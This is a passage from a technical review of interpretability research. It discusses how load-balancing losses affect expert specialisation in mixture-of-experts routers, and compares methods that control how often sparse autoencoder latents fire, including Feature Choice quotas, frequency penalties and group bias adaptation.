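When the scores are small, softmax is approximately linear. Each expert's probability is then $1/N$, plus $1/N$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the individual parts $\xi_t$. If $\widetilde W$ is the router matrix with the average row subtracted from every row, what remains is

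$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}\approx\frac{1}{N^2}\,\|\widetilde W\mu\|^2.$$

This is zero only if $\mu$ gives every expert the same score. The router then no longer uses the shared direction, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts are selected. In real training the task loss also acts on the router, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the direction's influence to shrink but not disappear.

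They propose this as an explanation for why microbatch balance destroys specialisation. The shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which prevents the router from settling on informative directions. A short extension of their calculation makes the effect clearer. Let every token of domain $d$ also share a part $c_d$, and let these parts average to zero over equally common domains. A microbatch from domain $d$ then has the mean $\mu+c_d$, and averaging the loss over such microbatches gives

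$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\|\widetilde W\mu\|^2+\frac{1}{D}\sum_d\|\widetilde W c_d\|^2\Big).$$

Over the global batch, the domain parts cancel and only the first term remains. The extra term that appears when balancing over microbatches directly penalises the router for using the directions that distinguish domains. So under these assumptions, microbatch balance would suppress domain specialisation even if the microbatches were large enough to measure the loads perfectly. The experiment with randomly sampled tokens also suggests this.

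The evidence from released models is weaker than the algebra. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss, token vectors become more similar in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not become similar to the same degree, because the router responds less to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, which uses bias-based balancing, shows no such suppression, but its token vectors don't become more similar with depth, so there is less for its router to suppress. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, AdamW and Muon. Comparing DeepSeek-V2-Lite with Moonlight, which shares its architecture, doesn't isolate the effect of balancing either, because the models differ in both balancing method and training algorithm.

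### A comparison with centring in sparse autoencoders

A shared offset causes a similar problem in SAEs. Simon and colleagues found that it can leave most latents dead before training starts. Subtracting the mean from the activations solves this. I inferred the comparison that follows from the equations, and neither group tested it.

The mean $\mu$ adds a constant, $w_i\cdot\mu$, to the score of each expert or latent. Centring removes only this constant. The closest equivalent in a router is a bias of $-w_i\cdot\mu$ on each expert's score, which also cancels the constant. An auxiliary loss removes more than the constant if it makes the router insensitive to the direction of $\mu$, because differences between tokens along that direction then cannot affect the selection either.

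For example, let tokens have the form $(10+u, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ vary around zero, and let expert A's score exceed expert B's by

$$0.5\,(10+u)+2v = 5+0.5u+2v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ stay between $-1$ and 1, the router chooses A for every token. A bias of $-5$ on A leaves $0.5u+2v$, so both properties still affect the choice. If the router instead gives the first coordinate zero weight, only $2v$ remains, so $u$ no longer affects the choice.

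This fits Hou and Yurtsever's finding that a bias evened out the load on mixed text without reducing mutual information, while the auxiliary loss reduced mutual information slightly. The match is only approximate because most models add the bias after the softmax or sigmoid, where a fixed offset does not exactly cancel a difference in the original scores.

The comparison also helps explain what goes wrong on narrow data. Subtracting the mean of a varied corpus removes something all tokens share, which doesn't distinguish them, but subtracting each document's own mean would remove much of what distinguishes a legal document from a recipe. Balancing the load within each document has a similar effect on the router.

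### Specialised routing that people cannot easily read

A specialised expert need not correspond to any category that people would recognise. Because a router is linear, tokens with similar vectors receive similar scores. But tokens with very different vectors often receive similar scores too, as plots from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show for five models. The claim in their abstract that similarity of the vectors is "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use is therefore too strong. The tokens that reach one expert may have nothing in common except their position along the few directions the router uses to compute scores.

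The word itself is a less reliable guide to which experts are used in deeper layers. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used largely the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer, but different ones in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also compared a difficult exam question with a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The two texts used nearly the same experts in the deepest layers while the model was processing them, but the patterns diverged once it started generating an answer to the question.

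To see how far this went, they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them based on how the model routed a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%. But it rose substantially when they included the model's answers, so the discarded experts were important.

Their explanation is that the deepest layers prepare the output, and gpt-oss-20b begins most answers in much the same way. Removing the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, reduced the effect, and a similar model without a reasoning phase did not show it. These results support the suspicion that the "standing committee" at the last token of exam questions partly reflects that token's position. They also mean that labels based only on prompts can miss most of what an expert does.

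Broad differences between domains can still be useful. Xu, Hong and colleagues looked for mathematics experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles images and text and selects 8 of 128 experts. They kept the experts whose selection frequency was more than 0.3 higher on mathematics problems than on general instructions. If all experts were selected equally often, each would have a frequency of 0.06. Most of the experts they kept were in the middle layers. Raising the scores of experts found this way improved performance on visual reasoning tasks in three models by up to 3.17%. The method needed only 20 examples and no description of what any single expert does.

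Finer distinctions are harder to recover. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through each of three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections, then measured the overlap between pairs of these sets in the same way as the committee study.

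Solutions to the same question by different writers overlapped by about 60%. That is no higher than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one writer's repeated solutions to the same question. The pattern held in all three models and across their layers.

The 60% is hard to judge on its own. If a model used all its experts almost equally, each set would contain about 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that mathematics and code use different experts, because all the questions were competition mathematics. But it means that the writer of a solution affects its routing about as much as the problem does. It would be hard to tell from the busiest experts alone whether two solutions by different writers answered the same question.

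## Controlling how often dictionary latents fire

Resampling and AuxK act on latents that have already stopped firing. Other methods set or limit the firing rate of every latent throughout training. How these methods affect what the latents represent depends on whether the permitted rates match how often concepts occur.

### One target for every latent

Some early sparse autoencoders, including those that Ng and colleagues described in 2011, gave every latent the same target rate. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this method as a common alternative to the L1 penalty. The researcher picks a target $\rho$, and training measures each latent's average activation $\hat\rho_i$ and penalises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target:

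$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_i) = \rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i}+(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}.$$

With a target average activation of 0.05, the penalty is 0.017 for a latent that averages 0.10, 0.33 for one that averages 0.40, and 0.041 for one that averages 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages averages both above and below the target, and it grows without limit as the average approaches zero. But a latent can average 0.05 by being fully active on 5% of inputs or barely active on all of them, so the target does not fix how often the latent fires.

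Sparse coding has a related device called homeostatic gain control, which amplifies the responses of units that have been too quiet and dampens those of units that have been too active. Researchers who train spiking neural networks use a similar idea. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) adds the penalty

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_j (f_j-f^*)^2,$$

which pulls each neuron's firing rate $f_j$ towards a common target $f^*$.

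The best target firing rate depends on what the units are for. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) shifts the pre-activations of ordinary neurons to keep their firing rates within a chosen range, so that a network can keep learning new tasks. It argues for intermediate rates, and one of its settings aims for 50%, the rate at which knowing whether a neuron fired gives the most information. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, that target would make about 8,192 of them active on every token, so the dictionary would no longer be sparse. Setting the same lower target for every latent would restore sparsity, but using one would still mean assuming that all concepts are equally common.

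### Giving each latent a quota of tokens

Ayonrinde allows the rates to differ. The method starts from a table of pre-activations with one row for each of $B$ tokens and one column for each of $F$ latents. If $k$ latents may be active per token on average, the SAE can keep $kB$ entries of this table and has to set the rest to zero. Ayonrinde assumes that the largest entries contribute most to the reconstruction, and compares three ways of choosing them:

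- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries in each row.
- Feature Choice keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each column, much as expert choice gives each expert a fixed number of tokens.
- Mutual Choice keeps the $kB$ largest entries in the whole table. BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at the same time, is very similar.

Suppose the SAE can keep three entries of this table:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
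|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Token B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Token C | 4 | 3 | 1 |

TopK keeps 9, 8 and 4, so only latent 1 fires. Feature Choice with a quota of one keeps 9, 6 and 2, so every latent fires, but token C has no active latents. Mutual Choice keeps 9, 8 and 6, so latent 3 doesn't fire and token C has no active latents. Only Feature Choice controls how often each latent fires.

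The quotas in Feature Choice follow a Zipf curve. Ayonrinde ranks the latents by how often they fire and gives the latent with rank $i$

$$m_i = \min\!\left(\left\lfloor\frac{C}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}\right\rfloor,\; m_{\max}\right)$$

tokens per batch. The constant $C$ makes the quotas add up to about $kB$, and $m_{\max}$ caps the largest ones. For activations of the size that GPT-2 uses, a fit to the measured frequencies gave $\alpha\approx 1$ and $\beta\approx 6.8$.

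These quotas let latents fire at very different rates. With 6,144 latents, 0.8% of them active (about 49 per token), and the paper's batch size of 1,536 tokens, the formula gives the most common latent 1,432 tokens, or 93% of the batch, unless the cap is lower. The latent with rank 100 gets 104 tokens and the rarest gets one. About 65 latents have quotas above 10% of the batch, so this dictionary can represent dense signals.

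The quotas fit rare features less well. If every latent has to fire in each batch, the smallest possible quota is one token per batch, so in this example a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would have to fire about 650 times too often during training. Larger dictionaries also need much larger batches. With 64 of 34 million latents active per token, the average latent fires once in about 530,000 tokens, and a batch smaller than that would not have enough activations for every latent to fire.

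Ayonrinde first trains the SAE with Mutual Choice and two auxiliary losses, AuxK and a loss that applies the same idea to latents that still fire but seem underused. A latent counts as underused if it is among the rarest 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank. An optional second stage switches to Feature Choice and drops both auxiliary losses. After training, a fixed threshold for each latent can replace the quotas, so the SAE can process a single token without comparing it with a batch.

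Feature Choice left no latents dead, as its quotas are designed to ensure. With about 6,000 latents, a TopK SAE also had none dead, while an ordinary ReLU SAE had 9%. The paper also reports no dead latents with 16 million and 34 million latents, but those results are hard to assess because the experiments it describes used GPT-2 and at most about 24,600 latents.

When Ayonrinde replaced GPT-2's original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, both new methods preserved more of the model's performance than TopK did at equal sparsity. The paper supports the claim that quotas can keep latents in use without harming reconstruction. It doesn't show that the latents are easier to understand, because it mentions an automated interpretability test but gives no scores.

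### Whether the quotas match the concepts

Replacing the Zipf quotas with equal ones lowered the share of GPT-2's performance that the SAE recovered by more than 10%. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that concepts are not equally common. The result is good evidence against equal quotas, but if both versions started from the same Mutual Choice SAE, part of the drop may have come from equal quotas undoing more of what the first stage had learned.

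Ayonrinde fitted the Zipf curve to the frequencies of *latents*, so it may not describe the frequencies of concepts. Even before training, an SAE's latent frequencies follow such a curve up to around rank 3,000, compared with rank 24,000 after training. An untrained SAE has learned no concepts, so some of the skew must come from the geometry of the activations and the random encoder directions.

The feedback loop between selection and learning may add to the skew during training. If so, the quotas would preserve some chance effects of early training along with any real differences between concepts.

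SAEs can also give common material a disproportionate share of latents. *Position* trained SAEs on artificial clusters whose frequencies followed a Zipf law, and found that the number of latents assigned to a cluster grew as its probability to the power 1.343, so a cluster ten times as common had about 22 times as many latents. If a token from either cluster activates the same number of latents, each latent in the common cluster fires less often than one in the rare cluster. How often a latent fires may therefore be a poor guide to the frequency of what it helps represent.

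Word frequencies follow a similar curve, which is still an independent reason to expect some skew. *Latent Terms* (2026) also describes the vocabularies it extracts from text-retrieval models as Zipfian. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Zipf frequencies by default in their artificial benchmark, and note that very rare features are hard to learn while very common ones dominate the reconstruction loss. But they base this choice partly on Ayonrinde's measurements, so their benchmark does not independently confirm the curve.

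### Penalising latents that fire too often

A penalty can discourage dense latents without giving every latent a quota. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU SAEs for this purpose. The usual penalty counts the active latents on each token. Averaged over a batch, it is proportional to $\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. This sum is the same whether one latent fires on 40% of tokens or four latents fire on 10% each. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

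$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant $p_0$ is the frequency at which the added squared term equals the original term. The penalty is almost unchanged well below $p_0$, and the squared term dominates well above it.

They also considered using the squared term alone. For $n$ latents,

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = n\left(\bar p^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(p)\right),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average frequency. If the average stays fixed, minimising this sum minimises the spread, so it pushes all latents towards equal use. Smith and colleagues rejected it because it removes very rare latents as well as very common ones. Keeping the original term is meant to act as a ceiling and leave the lower part of the distribution alone.

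Other penalties on frequency can have the opposite effect. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) penalises each latent through the ratio $\|f\|_1/\|f\|_2$, where the vector $f$ lists the latent's activations over a batch. The ratio does not change if all the activations shrink by the same factor, so the penalty, unlike an L1 penalty, does not push latents towards zero. If a latent fires equally strongly on a fraction $p$ of the batch, the ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$.

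The table compares the penalty for one latent that fires on 40% of tokens with the penalty for four latents that each fire on a different 10%. It uses $p_0=0.1$ and omits constant factors.

| Penalty per latent | One latent at 40% | Four latents at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ (the usual penalty) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $p(1+p/p_0)$ | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| $p^2$ | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| $\sqrt{p}$ | 0.63 | 1.26 |

Splitting a dense latent therefore lowers the DeepMind penalty but raises the square-root penalty, regardless of whether the latent represents one concept or several.

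Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely removed the dense latents and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same sparsity, but compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. The latent's interpretability score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The new penalty had no clear advantage when these scores were averaged with equal weight on each latent.

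Smith and colleagues also weighted each latent by how often it fires, because a latent that is hard to interpret matters more if it fires often. In their extreme example, most latents represent particular pairs of adjacent tokens, and a few dense latents reconstruct everything. An unweighted average would rate this SAE highly even though the easily described latents contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. With the weighting, the new penalty usually scored better than the standard one. Gated SAEs scored best when few latents were active, and the new SAEs' score rose again when many were active, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

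Splitting a latent does not automatically improve the weighted score. If four latents that each fire 10% of the time replace one that fires 40% of the time, and each is as hard to describe as the original, their combined weight and the average score stay the same. The improvement therefore means that either the new latents scored better or more of the activity moved to latents with good descriptions. But a higher score does not always mean a clearer concept, since dense latents are also harder to test.

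The link between density and interpretability varies in strength. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that denser latents were only slightly less interpretable in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band of an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Both results are correlations, so they do not show that making a latent fire less often would make it more interpretable.

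### Different ceilings for different latents

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) sets firing rates through the encoder biases. Its method, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group its own target frequency. By default there are ten groups, with targets spaced geometrically from 10% down to 0.1%. Common and rare concepts can therefore have latents in different groups.

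Ordinary gradient descent trains everything except the biases. Every 50 steps, the method checks how often each latent $m$ has fired recently. If its frequency $\hat p_m$ is above the target $p_k$ of its group, the method lowers its bias:

$$b_m \leftarrow \max\big(b_m-\gamma_-\,r_m,\,-1\big).$$

Here $r_m$ is the latent's highest recent pre-activation and $\gamma_-$ is a small step size. If the latent has fired on less than one token in a million, the method raises its bias:

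$$b_m \leftarrow \min\big(b_m+\gamma_+\,\bar r_k,\,0\big).$$

This step uses $\bar r_k$, the average of the highest pre-activations among the live latents in the group, because a dead latent's own value is zero.

The bias does not change at frequencies in between. A latent with a target of 10% can fire on 0.01% of tokens without correction, so the targets act as ceilings, with a very low floor. A latent for an extremely common feature can still stay above its target because the bias cannot fall below $-1$, and several latents in the experiments fired on more than 10% of tokens.

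This makes the constraint much looser than a quota. With about 66,000 latents, the default targets would permit roughly 1,600 active latents per token. Chen and colleagues found that a TopK SAE with 300 active latents reconstructed about as well as theirs, and that the two methods performed similarly at equal sparsity. Most latents in their SAE must therefore have been firing well below their ceilings, at rates determined by training rather than by the targets.

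### What the recovery theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a simplified version of the method learns at least one latent pointing in almost exactly the same direction as each true feature. This version has one group of latents and a bias that stays fixed during training. The theorem assumes that the features are random Gaussian directions and that each data point is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths.

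The guarantee needs several further conditions:

- All features must occur about equally often, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of features $n$.
- No feature may appear in more than a small fraction of another feature's examples. The fraction has to be well below $1/\sqrt n$.
- The dictionary must be extremely wide. If a feature has strength $h$ and the latents fire on a fraction $p$ of the data, the required width is about $n\,(1/p)^{1/h^2}$.
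- The firing rate must be higher than the frequency $f$ of the features, but below roughly $\sqrt f$.

For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the last condition allows rates between 0.01% and about 1%. The theorem therefore supports a loose upper limit on a latent's firing rate more than it supports matching that rate exactly to the frequency of the latent's concept. It also gives a reason to use several groups, because a rate that suits a common feature may be too high for a rare one.

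The condition on width matters less in practice. With three equally strong features per data point and a firing rate of 1%, the formula requires a million latents per feature, yet the experiments on artificial data succeeded with at most three per feature. In the proof, latents learn independently, so many can learn the same feature. In a real SAE, once a latent has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so other latents can learn something else.

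The limit on overlap is more serious for language. In an experiment with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. Real concepts often overlap far more. For example, every token that is the word "short" also starts with S, an overlap of 100%. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in pairs of this kind.

The theorem also assumes that features occur at similar frequencies, so it doesn't cover the unequal frequencies that the groups are meant to handle. The evidence for the groups comes from an experiment in which half of the features were rarer than the other half. With a single target, recovery dropped considerably when the rare features were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. With several groups, the SAE still recovered a sizeable share of the rare features when they were less than 0.1 times as common. Grouping gave no clear advantage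 when the features differed in strength instead of frequency. This experiment is the best evidence here that flexible ceilings can accommodate concepts with unequal frequencies, although it used only artificial data.

Chen and colleagues then trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Group bias adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK at equal sparsity and better than an L1 penalty or a single target firing rate. Since nobody knows the model's true features, they checked whether SAEs trained from three random seeds learned the same directions. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

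These comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33 out of 66,000), ranked by peak activation or by how far the peak stood out from the latent's usual values. Consistent latents also aren't necessarily interpretable, since two SAEs could learn the same overcrowded latent.

### When a dense signal has no dense latent

Smith and colleagues doubt that removing dense latents is always right. Some may represent real directions that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty may only split an obscure dense latent into several equally obscure rare ones. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* goes further, arguing that if dense latents are axes of a subspace the model uses all the time, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model.

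However, splitting is not always possible. Suppose a signal varies along a single direction, with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A latent that depends only on this direction fires either above some threshold or below one. If no latent may fire on more than 10% of tokens, these latents can cover only values above 0.9 and below 0.1, no matter how many there are. The SAE has to reconstruct everything in between with a constant, which leaves 51% of the signal's variance unexplained. Latents could divide the signal into ranges only if the model represented it along a curve, so that each range had its own direction.

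The remaining variance then stays in the error or moves to latents for other things. It could move through hedging. If the signal tends to be higher in code than elsewhere, adding a little of its direction to the decoder direction of every latent for code reduces the error. The signal would then be spread across many rarer latents, which could still look monosemantic because they fire on the right texts.

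This is a prediction from simplified cases, but some results fit it. The penalty of Smith and colleagues raised the reconstruction error only slightly, so other latents probably took over most of what the dense ones had reconstructed. It is unknown whether they did so by splitting the signals cleanly or by hedging. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the highest target to 5% made reconstruction worse, and recommend a value between 10% and 50%. A low ceiling therefore seems to harm reconstruction even when it applies to latents gradually and with exceptions.

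*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares TopK with AEN-SAEs, which spread activation over groups of correlated latents. With about 128 active latents per token, the most active 10% of latents in the TopK SAE accounted for 86% of the total activation. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.903 with TopK to 0.670 with AEN-SAEs, and only about 3% of latents were dead, though explained variance was modestly lower. The paper also reports less redundancy among the latents. But these measures would improve whether the method divided a common signal into meaningful parts or scattered it over latents that happen to occur with it, so they don't show which happened.

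Sun and colleagues' method could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would train an SAE without the penalty, find the subspace its dense latents span, and check how a second SAE, trained with the penalty, reconstructs that subspace. The penalty has split the signal if a few dedicated latents account for most of the reconstruction, but if thousands of latents each contribute a little, it has made them more overcrowded.

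McDougall and colleagues trained the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs, which cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with an aggressive penalty on dense latents. They added this frequency penalty to the main sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active latents near a target. In their measurements over 50,000 sequences, no latent fired more than 10% of the time. They did not test where the dense signals went. Finding no dense position latent in these SAEs therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 lacks such a signal, because the training was designed to remove dense latents.
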